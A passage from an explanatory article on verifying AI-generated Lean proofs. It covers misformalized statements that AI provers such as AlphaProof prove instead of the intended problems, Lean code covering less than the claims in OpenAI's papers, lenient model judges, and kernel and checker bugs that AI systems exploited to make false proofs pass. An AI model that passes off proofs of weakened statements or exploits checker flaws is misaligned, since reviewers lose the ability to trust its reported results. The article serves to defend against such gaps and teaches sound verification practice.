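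Simplifications like these can make an AI system look much better than it is. The researchers had one system translate the English problems into Lean and another write the proofs, and human experts judged whether the translations were faithful. In the strongest pairing, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems. That figure fell to 49.2% when the researchers gave no credit for heavily simplified versions of the original competition problems, so more than a third of the accepted proofs were valid proofs of easier problems.

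ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 undergraduate exercises, had similar problems. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports mistakes in 118 of its entries, or 32%. In each of three rounds, the auditors read every statement, then ran an AI prover and examined its proofs to find flaws in the statements that they had missed. They also ran programs that search for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. Reading alone would probably have found fewer mistakes.

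### Corrections to *Formal Conjectures*

Google DeepMind's collection now has 7,559 statements. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, and contributors have still had to correct 291 unfaithful statements. *Formal Conjectures* sorts the corrections by cause:

| Cause of the mistake | Corrections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting or mistranslating part of the source | 140 | A missing hypothesis made the statement false |
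| Overlooking how Lean treats a type or function | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" included the zeros above a polynomial's degree |
| Missing a convention the source takes for granted | 23 | The source meant every sufficiently large N, and the Lean version covered every N |
| Copying a change that crept into the literature | 15 | "Exactly" replaced "at most" |
| Misreading Lean's syntax | 9 | A bracket was in the wrong place |
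| Copying a mathematical error from the source | 1 | Erdős problem 728 |

The polynomial example shows how small these mistakes can be. In Lean, every polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above the degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial satisfied the original definition.

The 291 mistakes are ones that somebody found and fixed, and some occurred in internal drafts, so dividing 291 by 7,559 does not show that 4% of the statements are wrong. The team got a better estimate by auditing a fixed set of 100 statements after releasing it. Half were research theorems and the rest were simpler, such as tests of definitions. The team found 14 unfaithful statements, which it treats as a minimum.

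Seven of the 14 differed slightly from the intended meaning but were at least as hard to prove, four were unprovable, and only three were weaker than intended. Lean will never accept a proof of the four unprovable statements, so the three weaker ones are the danger for a reader who learns that Lean has accepted a proof.

Even if only three in 100 formal statements are too weak, they can make up a much larger share of what an AI system proves, because weak statements are the ones it is most likely to prove. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 formal conjectures are accidentally easy, and that an AI system can prove all of those but only 2% of the faithful ones. It will produce 30 proofs of wrong statements and about 19 of faithful ones. If it could prove half of the faithful ones, the wrong statements would account for only about 6% of its proofs.

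These numbers are invented, but the DeepMind team has seen the same effect. It regularly runs AlphaProof, an AI system that searches for Lean proofs, on the whole collection. According to *Formal Conjectures*, inspecting the resulting proofs and disproofs "primarily reveals misformalizations", so the team checks every claimed solution of an open conjecture by hand.

*Formal Conjectures* covers many fields, and some kinds of mathematics are safer to formalize than others. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses conjectures about integer sequences. Google's Gemini model selected them from a list of 2,649, and a Gemini-based agent formalized them. The paper rates the risk of mistakes as relatively low because such conjectures generally involve only integers and elementary operations. This removes the danger of a mistake deep in a chain of definitions, but the 103 corrections in the table's second row include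 slips about 0 and about subtraction of natural numbers, which can occur in even the simplest statement.

### An AI system solves the wrong Erdős problem

One of the 15 mistakes that came from the literature led AlphaProof to solve a much easier problem than the intended one. The problem is number 918 on a website that catalogues the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colors its points need so that no line connects two points of the same color. Graphs can be infinite, and infinite sets come in different sizes. The smallest is ℵ₀, the size of the set of whole numbers, followed by ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. In 1968 Erdős and András Hajnal asked whether a graph with ℵ₂ points can need ℵ₂ colors if any ℵ₁ of its points, with all the lines between them, need at most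 ℵ₀.

When Erdős restated the problem in 1969, the words "at most" were missing. A draft for *Formal Conjectures* also omitted them, so it required exactly ℵ₀ colors for any ℵ₁ points. AlphaProof found a trivial solution to that version.

The draft question takes only a few lines to settle. Suppose such a graph exists, pick any ℵ₁ of its points and color them with ℵ₀ colors. A set of size ℵ₁ is too large to consist of ℵ₀ groups with at most ℵ₀ members each, so some color must appear on ℵ₁ points. No line connects two points of the same color, so these ℵ₁ points need only one color. But the draft requires any ℵ₁ points to need ℵ₀ colors, so no such graph exists and the answer to the draft question is no.

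The argument doesn't apply to the original question, which allows a set of ℵ₁ points to need only one color. After the discovery, the team changed "equal to" to "at most" in the Lean statement. The draft agreed with the 1969 paper, so a reader would have had to go back to 1968 to see the mistake.

An error in the formal statement of another Erdős problem did no harm. In 2025 Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, another AI prover, on the collection's version of problem 124, which is about writing integers as sums of powers. The Lean statement included an unintended hypothesis, which made it weaker than it should have been. Aristotle's proof never used that hypothesis, so it also proves the statement without it. Anyone who suspects that a hypothesis doesn't belong in a theorem can delete it, adjust the proof if necessary and run Lean again.

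Despite such errors, a public collection helps when somebody else wrote the formal statement before the proof existed, because the AI system could not choose an easier one. In 2026, for example, mathematicians checked a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials, against a statement that was already in *Formal Conjectures*. OpenAI also used the collection's statement for its Navier–Stokes proof.

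### OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems on October 6, 2026, but few of them had a well-known statement already available. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promises more, but gives no number.

Kevin Buzzard writes on Xena that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers. Later in the same post he refers to 290 theorems with Lean code. He does not explain the difference, but there were nearly two papers for each problem, so several papers could share one main theorem. If he meant 290 papers, that would be 40% of the release, and he may have taken the two figures at different times. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42% four days after the release. These figures do not settle the exact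 share, but by any of them, more than half of the papers had no Lean code to check.

Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems (13%), the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published the papers while some formalizations were incomplete and included the code it had.

Buzzard's example is paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's conjecture in full generality. The conjecture, open since 1960, is a problem in commutative algebra about multiplicity, a number that measures how irregular an algebraic shape is at a point. The main theorem in the Lean code, however, is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers that an impressive achievement already, but even if the code passes the check, a human referee must still check the argument from the corollary to the conjecture. theHigherGeometer (2026),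 posting on Mastodon, believes that the paper on the homotopy hypothesis, another well-known conjecture, has the same gap.

OpenAI's later release on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture also claims more in English than in Lean. The conjecture is that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the sphere's smooth structure. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains, the Lean proof covers one counterexample. That is enough to refute the conjecture, but the six accompanying papers claim infinitely many.

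The October paper on the zeta function is at the other extreme. It proves that ζ has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's `riemannZeta`, so there is little room for manipulation. Mathlib assigns ζ a nonzero default value at s = 1, which lies in this region, so that value cannot make the theorem false.

OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Buzzard notes that none of the three had Lean code. Papers with Lean code may well be more reliable, since Lean would reject a step with the wrong sign, but three withdrawals are very little evidence of this. If Lean code made no difference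 and 45% of papers had it, three papers chosen at random would all lack it about one time in six. The three withdrawals were also not independent, because they resulted from the same error. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics.

The 13% figure measures how often the Lean code covers less than the paper, not how often theorems in the release are false. Any mathematician who reads Lean can find these gaps by comparing the two main theorems. The remaining 250 or so are harder to assess, because their statements could be unfaithful in less obvious ways. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not done the tests for many papers, though he had no reason to believe that any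 would fail.

The error rates from miniF2F or ProofNet can't fill that gap, because different people and systems wrote the statements in those benchmarks at a different time. Specialists could get a usable estimate by checking a random sample. If they found no mistakes in a sample of 50, the error rate would probably be below 6%.

### Can software check whether a statement is faithful?

Specialists who can read both Lean and the mathematics are scarce, so developers have tried to automate the comparison. Usually, a language model translates the formal statement back into English, and then a second model, or the same one, judges whether the translation means the same thing as the original informal statement.

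Translating a formal statement back into English can hide a mistake. Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem would become "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". A judge who takes "natural number" to mean a positive whole number, as many mathematicians do, would miss that Lean's natural numbers include zero, which makes the Lean version false.

Ospanov and colleagues compared a model's verdicts with those of human experts for two translation systems, Herald and Kimina. The figures below are the percentages of miniF2F test problems for which each judge accepted a translation:

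| Translator | Attempts per problem | Accepted by the model | Accepted by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | up to 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | up to 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |

With a single attempt, the model was stricter than the humans, and for Kimina it rejected many good translations. With up to 128 attempts it was far too lenient, probably because the system needs only one acceptance. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of bad translations, and a translator makes 128 independent attempts that are all wrong, the chance that at least one passes is about 92%. So when a developer reports that a model approved a translation, readers also need to know how many others the model rejected first.

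A stricter method automates the equivalence test. Two systems translate the same problem separately, and a prover searches for a proof that the two formal statements are equivalent. This proof must not rely on a solution to the problem. Lean can check it, so nobody has to rely on a model to judge whether the translations agree.

Agreement is good evidence only if the translators tend to make different mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1% of problems, and they will make the same mistake even less often. But two models trained on much the same Lean code may make the same mistakes, such as overlooking that Lean's natural numbers include 0. In the worst case, they would always make the same mistakes, so Lean would confirm that the two wrong translations are equivalent, and the second translation would add no protection.

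Even very different models can share an error if it is in the text they translate. Any number of them could have read the 1969 version of Erdős's graph problem and produced equivalent statements that all said "exactly ℵ₀". Possible remedies are to give the models different sources, such as the original paper and a later survey, or to have a mathematician write the second version from memory of the problem.

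Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. No program can answer that question in every case, but a program can make a guess that is eventually right by starting with "never stops" and changing its answer if the other program stops. They argue that even guesses of guesses, stacked to any fixed depth, are not enough to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical texts.

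Their result rules out a program that translates every text faithfully. It gives no error rate for the texts mathematicians write, and someone checking a single theorem only has to resolve the ambiguities in that theorem. Sometimes the best way to do so is to change the English. Erdős problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f of degree k has infinitely many values not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. The answer is obviously no if the (k − 2)th power of one prime divides every value of f. Several attempts to state the problem in Lean exposed this and other gaps, and the English statement now includes the missing hypotheses.

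## Running the check

Readers who have a formal statement they trust can use a computer to check whether the released code proves it. A formal proof usually comes as a project, a folder of Lean files plus a list of the libraries they use. A full check has six steps: get the code and isolate it from the rest of the machine, compile it, list the axioms, compare the theorem with a separately written statement, export the proof, and recheck the export. Someone who says a proof "compiles in Lean" may have done only the second step, which does not catch several serious defects.

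### Getting the code and isolating it

Each project has a file naming the version of Lean it needs and another, the manifest, listing the exact version of every library. This means that everyone who builds the project gets the same libraries from the same places, according to *Lake*, the manual for Lean's build tool in the Lean Language Reference. The reader, or someone helping them, should confirm that the manifest points to the official Mathlib, because an altered copy could change the meaning of even a statement the reader typed in themselves.

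Compiling a Lean project also runs its authors' code, because tactics are programs that Lean runs to construct the proofs. These programs can do anything the user's account is allowed to do. The Lean Language Reference warns that a determined attacker could use them to compromise the machine, after which no further check could be trusted. Before Kevin Buzzard compiled Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put it in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. He writes on Xena that AI-generated code "can in theory delete all your files".

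Lean's own checking commands use a program called bubblewrap to set up a sandbox. Inside it, the project can write only to its own working folder and cannot read the user's personal files. It can use the internet only while it downloads libraries. Bubblewrap runs only on Linux, so people with other computers need a Linux virtual machine or access to someone else's Linux machine.

The working folder should start with no compiled files. Lean's build tool reuses compiled files if their sources have not changed, so if a project arrived with compiled files, the reader might check those instead of the source code. People often make an exception for Mathlib and download a compiled copy. Reservoir's *Comparator* allows this as long as the reader trusts that nobody has changed the definitions in that copy. Sutherland's byte-for-byte comparison of the Mathlib files, described earlier, removed that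 doubt for the Riemann hypothesis.

### What survives a successful build

The command `lake build` compiles the project. If it finishes without errors, Lean has processed every file in the build, and it has probably exposed any mistakes that an honest author made in the proofs. But a build can also succeed in each of these cases:

| Defect | Visible after a build? | Step that catches it |
|---|---|---|
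| A placeholder stands for a missing proof | As a warning | Listing the axioms |
| The author added an axiom | No | Listing the axioms |
| Lean took the result of a calculation on trust | No | Listing the axioms |
| The project redefines a word or symbol in the statement | No | Comparing with a separate statement |
| The main theorem is missing or differs from the one announced | No | Comparing with a separate statement |
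| A program added a theorem without sending it to the kernel | No | Rechecking the proof |

The warning about a placeholder is easy to overlook in the output of a large project. By default, a build fails only on errors, but the `--wfail` option makes it fail on warnings too. The list of axioms is more dependable, because it covers everything the theorem relies on, including files the reader never opens.

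The calculations in the third row appear in that list as entries with `_native` in their names. An author can have Lean turn a calculation into an ordinary program, run it and accept the answer, which can be much faster than using the kernel. Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each such calculation. Independent checkers cannot confirm the answers because they do not have Lean's compiler.

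Whether to accept an extra axiom is a matter of judgment. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute could imagine accepting one that stood in for an important earlier result too hard to verify in Lean, but thought that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

The list can change from one version of Lean to the next even when nothing is wrong. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers that uses two of the standard axioms in Lean 4.35 and all three in Lean 4.36. The theorem and its proof are the same, but the newer version finds a different proof of a fact they depend on. When the site's owners tried the newest Lean on 26 of their files, two no longer compiled. Anyone who reports a check should therefore state the version of Lean.

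The first three steps are enough if the project's author is honest. They are weaker against someone trying to cheat, because the build result and the list of axioms both come from a copy of Lean that has just run the project's own code.

### Comparing the theorem with a trusted statement

In May 2025, Rute proposed in the Zulip Chat Archive that Lean's developers provide an official tool to trace axioms and compare theorem statements. The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, later wrote one called Comparator. It was meant for AIMO, a series of competitions in which AI systems write Lean proofs and the organizers need a checker the systems cannot fool. Current versions of Lean include it as the command `lake comparator`.

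Comparator needs two Lean files. The first, the challenge, states the theorem with `sorry` where the proof should be. The reader writes this file or gets it from somebody they trust. For the theorem that the sum of two even integers is even, it could look like this:

```
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := sorry
```

The second file, the solution, comes from the person or AI system claiming to have a proof, and the reader does not have to trust it. It contains a theorem with the same name and statement, and `hm.add hn` in place of `sorry`. A short configuration file tells Comparator what to compare:

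```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["sum_of_evens"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"]
}
```

The first two entries name the two files. The third lists the theorems the solution has to prove, and the last lists the axioms it may use. The person who writes the challenge also writes these entries, because someone trying to cheat could otherwise permit another axiom.

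Comparator compiles both files in the sandbox and converts them to the kernel's core language. It then compares the two statements of `sum_of_evens`, along with every definition they depend on, directly or indirectly. Next it looks for axioms not on the list, and finally runs the solution through the kernel.

Comparator rejects a solution that proves the theorem only for natural numbers (ℕ), because the original theorem is about integers (ℤ). It also rejects a solution that has its own definition of `Even`, true of every integer. The two theorems look identical on the page, but their definitions of `Even` differ. A solution that contains `sorry` is rejected too, because `sorry` uses the axiom `sorryAx`, which is not permitted.

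The match has to be exact, so Comparator would also reject a solution that proves n + m is even instead of m + n. The author can fix this by adding a theorem that derives the challenge's version from their own. Besides the listed theorems, the solution can contain any number of definitions and lemmas that nobody has to read, and the same four-line challenge works however long the proof is.

Some challenges require an object as well as a proof. One of Reservoir's examples requires a natural number called `large` and a proof that 37 < `large`, and 38 is an acceptable answer. A person has to check such answers, because Comparator can accept one that doesn't settle the question. For example, a challenge might pose the question of whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by leaving a blank for an equivalent statement. Someone could fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself, and Comparator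 would accept it because every statement is equivalent to itself.

The reader should write the challenge before compiling any of the solution, since hostile code could alter the challenge file. It also matters who wrote the challenge. OpenAI's October release included its own challenges, and the one for the paper on Lech's conjecture states only the corollary, so someone who saw "accepted" could easily think the run had confirmed the conjecture.

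### Exporting and rechecking the proof

Comparator checks an export, a text file that lists every definition, statement and proof in the core language. The file contains no programs, so a checker can read it without running any of the project's code. According to the online guide *Trust*, exporting is the only way to avoid relying on the parts of Lean outside the kernel, such as the elaborator. The reader still relies on the operating system, the hardware and the program that writes the export.

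Exports are not meant for people to read. In the discussion of Breitner's *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026), a collection of tests for checkers, James Hanson notes that the export of the lemma n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1 is 572 lines long. The lemma's proof in Lean is a single word, `rfl`, after the names of the variables. In the export, each part of each formula has its own entry, and the entries refer to one another by number.

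An older tool, lean4checker, skips the export and runs the compiled Lean files through the kernel again. It catches theorems that somebody added without a kernel check, and projects can run it automatically after every change. But it doesn't check axioms or detect whether the main theorem is missing. It also relies on the compiled files having the right format, so an attacker could try to defeat the check with a deliberately damaged file.

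An export also makes it possible to use other people's checkers. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, counts 36 of them in *Riemann con leche* (2026) and strongly recommends using several.

Lean 4.35, released in October 2026, added `lake check`, a simpler command for people who have no challenge file. It compiles the project in the sandbox, exports it, and runs the export through the kernel. It also reports the axioms and fails if any of them is not one of the standard three. With the option `--paranoid`, all the other checkers that come with Lean must accept the proof as well. The exit code is 0 if the project passed, 1 if it failed, and 2 if the check could not run. A code of 2 is not evidence for or against the proof, so a script that automates the check must treat it separately from a pass or a failure.

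`lake check` does not compare the theorem with anything, so a project whose only theorem is 1 + 1 = 2 passes, whatever its title. It also covers only the files the project builds by default. It is useful to readers who have found the main theorem in the code, made sure it is part of the build and judged its statement for themselves. For anyone else, `lake comparator` is the better choice.

### When the displayed statement is not the one proved

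Comparator also addresses a worry much older than Lean. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) asked how a supposed machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could give someone reason to believe the theorem. Pollack separated the question of whether the file is a proof in the formal system, which independent checkers can answer, from the question of whether it proves the theorem its author claims. A reader needs the answer to both.

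A proof assistant can mislead users about which theorem it has checked, even if its kernel has no mistakes. The program stores a theorem as a large structure with every detail spelled out. A separate part, the printer, shortens that structure so that people can read it, and may leave out a detail that matters. Users could then see a famous theorem on the screen when the kernel had accepted a different statement.

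Wiedijk (2012) named the problem after Pollack in *Pollack-inconsistency*. A system avoids it only if it can correctly read back the formulas it has printed. Wiedijk examined several systems, including the proof assistants Isabelle and Harrison's HOL Light. In a message to the Isabelle mailing list, Ken Kubota was amused by how far Wiedijk had stretched HOL Light's printing and reading functions.

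Lean can fail the same test. If somebody copied Voss's equation `dist 0 1 = dist 0 1`, whose two sides use different distances, from the screen back into Lean, it would parse both sides the same way, producing a different, trivial statement. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the display is right. A system that printed "true" as "false" and read "false" as "true" would recover every formula correctly and still mislead anyone reading the screen.

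Comparator avoids the printer because it compares the statements in the core language. The reader looks only at the text of the challenge. If the challenge imports only Mathlib, Lean interprets that text using Mathlib's notation, and the untrusted project cannot affect the interpretation. The reader still has to trust Lean to interpret a few lines correctly. Readers who doubt even that can use one of the independent checkers that print statements in raw form, without custom notation.

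This protects only people who read the challenge file. A screenshot of a theorem in an editor, or a statement pasted into a blog post, shows the output of the proof assistant's printer.

### Compiling 13 million lines

Buzzard got the Fermat proof to compile only on the 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him. This answered the second of his four questions, whether the code compiles, but did not by itself show what the code proves or whether other checkers would accept it.

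Few readers can borrow a machine like that, and projects are still growing. De Moura puts Mathlib at 2.5 million lines and a project on the Courtade–Kumar theorem at more than 50 million. Some members of the Lean community have proposed libraries of over a billion lines.

Computing time may not be the main obstacle to rechecking them. At the fastest speed mentioned earlier, about 100 seconds for all of Mathlib, the Fermat proof would take about nine minutes if the time grew in proportion to the number of lines. This is a rough guess, since AI-written lines may take longer to check than Mathlib's. But de Moura says the current method of rechecking does not scale to projects of this size, and he wants a more compact export format and a way to recheck only the parts that have changed. Both remedies suggest that the difficulty is processing one enormous text file from beginning to end.

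Until those improvements arrive, people can save work by trusting part of the project. For example, they can use a compiled copy of Mathlib, or tell lean4checker to assume Mathlib is correct and replay only the new files. This is reasonable because thousands of people compile and use Mathlib, but it helps much less with the Fermat proof, most of which is new code.

### Relying on somebody else's run

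Most people will never run these commands and will instead read that somebody else did. They then rely on that person to have checked the released code rather than an earlier draft, to have checked it against the right statement, and to have reported the result honestly. They also rely on that person's machine and checkers to have worked properly.

Published hashes address the first two of these points. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single letter in the file gives a different hash, and with a good method nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. If the person who ran the check publishes the hashes of the project and the challenge, a reader can download both, compute their hashes on an ordinary laptop, and confirm that the files are the same. A reader who can judge the statement in the challenge, or knows someone who can,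 then no longer has to take anybody's word for what the check covered.

A hash does not show that anyone ran the check or that the proof passed. The person who ran it can provide some evidence by publishing the full report, which `lake comparator` and `lake check` produce with the `--json` option. The report records the outcome of every step, and for Comparator it also includes the configuration, so readers can see which axioms the challenge allowed. Somebody could still forge a report, and only running the check again can rule that out.

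Repeated runs are worth more when they differ. If ten people use the same downloaded copy of Mathlib and the same version of one checker, a fault in either will affect all ten. Two people who compile everything from source on their own machines and use different checkers may provide better evidence. It also matters who owns the machine. Buzzard chose what to run, but he ran it on hardware owned by Anthropic, whose proof he was examining. Tampering by Anthropic is far-fetched, but with a second run elsewhere, nobody would have to consider it.

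Readers with a modest computer can also leave only the heavy work to others. According to The Lean Language Reference, somebody with more computing power can compile a very large proof and produce the export. The reader then gives that export to Comparator along with their own challenge. Comparator does not check that the export came from the published project. But if the export contains a valid proof of the reader's statement, the theorem has a proof, even if a stranger supplied the file and lied about where it came from. The reader needs to trust the stranger only on questions such as who deserves the credit.

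Anyone running the check should use the latest version of each checker. De Moura reports that in July 2026 a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker that was one week out of date.

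## How far to trust the checker

The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed two checkers, so a reader who has run every check may still wonder whether the checkers are right. For an accepted proof to be valid, the logic has to be consistent, meaning nobody can reach a contradiction by applying its rules correctly. The kernel's code has to apply those rules as intended. The compiler has to turn that code into a working program without introducing mistakes, and the software the program uses as it runs, such as its arithmetic library, has to be correct. The processor and memory also have to work properly.

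A single fault in the checker can be enough to make every statement provable. Lean has a statement called `False`, which has no proof if the logic is consistent. Every other statement follows from `False`, just as it does from contradictory hypotheses, so people usually demonstrate a soundness bug by giving a short proof of `False`.

### The logic and the hardware

In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in how mathematicians then reasoned about sets. It concerns the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves. If this set is an element of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Hales describes two responses. Ernst Zermelo wrote axioms for set theory that rule out such a set, and Russell developed type theory, in which the sentence describing the set is a syntax error. Most mathematicians today use a version of set theory called ZFC as their foundation, while Lean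 uses a type theory.

People who trust set theory have good reason to trust Lean's logic too. Werner showed in 1997 how to translate ZFC into a type theory much like Lean's, and how to translate that type theory back into a slightly extended ZFC. Mario Carneiro, who developed the checker described in *Lean4Lean* (2024), had earlier proved a similar result for Lean itself, that its logic is consistent if set theory is. The published version of *Lean4Lean* states the exact assumption as ZFC plus the existence of n inaccessible cardinals, for each whole number n. These are infinite sizes so large that the operations of ZFC cannot reach them from smaller sets. ZFC cannot prove that they exist, but set theorists have worked with them for nearly a century without finding a contradiction.

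Hardware can produce a wrong result because of a random fault or a design flaw. To make a false proof pass, a random fault, such as a flipped bit in memory, would have to turn a rejection into an acceptance, and it is very unlikely to do so again when somebody repeats the check. A design flaw affects every processor of the same model. Alan Coopersmith (2026), on the security mailing list oss-security, gives the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that formal proofs about software did not guard against because the processors behaved differently from the models in the proofs. Those flaws leak secret data but do not change the results of calculations, so they would not make a checker accept a false proof. Running the check on a different make of processor would guard against a design flaw that could.

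The faults people found in Lean in 2026 were in the kernel's code and the software underneath it, not in the logic or the hardware.

### Two designs for a proof checker

Robin Milner designed the programming language ML so that LCF could protect its kernel. In LCF, "theorem" is a type of data, like "integer", and only a few functions inside the kernel can create one. Each function carries out one rule of the logic. The function for modus ponens takes two theorems, and if they have the forms "p implies q" and "p", it returns the theorem "q". Otherwise it reports an error. Tactics can call these functions in any order, but ML rejects any program that would create a theorem any other way.

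An LCF system can discard each proof step after carrying it out, because it cannot produce a theorem without a valid proof. This saves a lot of memory, but it usually leaves no proof to share. To recheck the theorem, another person has to rerun the original code in the same proof assistant.

N. G. de Bruijn's Automath led to the other design. According to the de Bruijn criterion, a proof assistant should produce complete proofs that a simple, separately written program can check. Users then don't have to trust the proof assistant, and if they distrust the available checkers, they can write their own. Lean meets this criterion. Like LCF, it sends every theorem through a kernel, but it keeps the proof afterwards. These proofs take up a lot of space. The export of Mathlib in Breitner's Kernel Arena is 5.9 gigabytes.

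The two traditions also tend to give the kernel different amounts of work. In Lean, an author can introduce a new type, called an inductive type, by listing the ways to build its objects. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel checks whether the declaration is safe and then generates the rules for using the type, including proof by induction. If the kernel gets either step wrong, the new rules may contradict each other.

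In Isabelle, an LCF-style proof assistant, a program outside the kernel does this job. It constructs the new type from sets that the logic already provides and proves the induction rule as a theorem. If the program has a bug, the proof fails and no false theorem results. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, spent years on such constructions and compares the work to breaking rocks. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he calls it "honest toil", after Russell's remark that postulating what you want has the advantages of theft over honest toil.

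### The bugs of 2026

Until recently, soundness bugs in Lean were rare. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, in its entire release history. Breitner says this changed in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs. People using AI found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the bug gave attackers nothing new, because they could use it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to cheat.

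The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found a counterexample. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and it passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

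De Moura's postmortem attributes the acceptance to two unrelated bugs. The bug in Lean's kernel affected inductive types whose declarations use other types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel first rewrites such a declaration in a simpler form. If part of the declaration made no difference to the objects of the type, the rewriting dropped that part before the kernel had checked it, so an author could hide a meaningless expression there. Nanoda did check that part, but the old version did not check the name of an object's type when an expression extracted a component from the object. The false proof used both bugs by placing an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that Lean's kernel left unchecked.

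Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it, a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. A third checker, Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the kernel's.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI later searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found other programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on August 10, list five definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz proof. Only two of the five can still make Lean's kernel accept an invalid exported proof. The other three require a malicious program running alongside the kernel, and an export contains no programs.

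The search continued in August, and Lean 4.33.1, released on August 21, fixed four further faults:

| Fault | Location | Effect on other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel sometimes let a proof be used as data | Kernel | Nanoda also accepted the false proof |
| The kernel's answers about equality could depend on earlier questions | Kernel | Nanoda rejected both false proofs built on it |
| A counter could overflow and corrupt memory | Lean's runtime | Nanoda was unaffected |
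| Rare calculations gave wrong answers | GMP, an arithmetic library | Checkers that don't use GMP were unaffected |

The first of these shows how a small oversight can lead to a contradiction. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a feature called proof irrelevance (Broekhoff, 2025, *Don't trust, verify*). Take the statement that some odd number is greater than 2. One proof might use 3 and another 5. Since Lean treats the two proofs as equal, a function that extracted the number from a proof would give 3 = 5. The kernel forbids such functions, but in some cases it failed to recognize that something was a proof.

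The fault involving equality came from a time-saving shortcut. If the kernel had found that a equals b and that b equals c, it concluded that a equals c. That inference is correct, but the kernel's equality test is incomplete, so it sometimes fails to recognize equal expressions. The kernel could therefore reject the equality of a and c, then accept it a little later. An OpenAI agent used these changing results to build a definition with two incompatible parts, and derived `False` from it in two ways.

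The remaining faults were below the kernel. A program that used at least 18 gigabytes of memory could push one of the runtime's counters past its limit, after which Lean might reuse memory that still held part of a proof. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), the security company Trail of Bits described another runtime fault, which affected how Lean cuts up strings of text. The "proof" worked only by having Lean accept the result of a compiled calculation without checking it, and its list of axioms showed this.

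### Paulson's criticism and de Moura's defense

Paulson published his criticism two days after the Collatz fix. He wrote that he was not gloating, since people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. But he thought the episode showed that stored proofs were a burden with little benefit. He compared keeping them to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't start either. In *Who Watches the Provers?* (March 2026), de Moura had presented a stored proof as a certificate that anyone could check independently. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted.

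Paulson also blamed stored proofs for the breakdown itself. He argued that the logics that use them seem to need inductive types and recursion in the kernel, and the bugs were in those parts. He recommended HOL Light or HOL4, whose kernels contain much less, to anyone concerned mainly with soundness.

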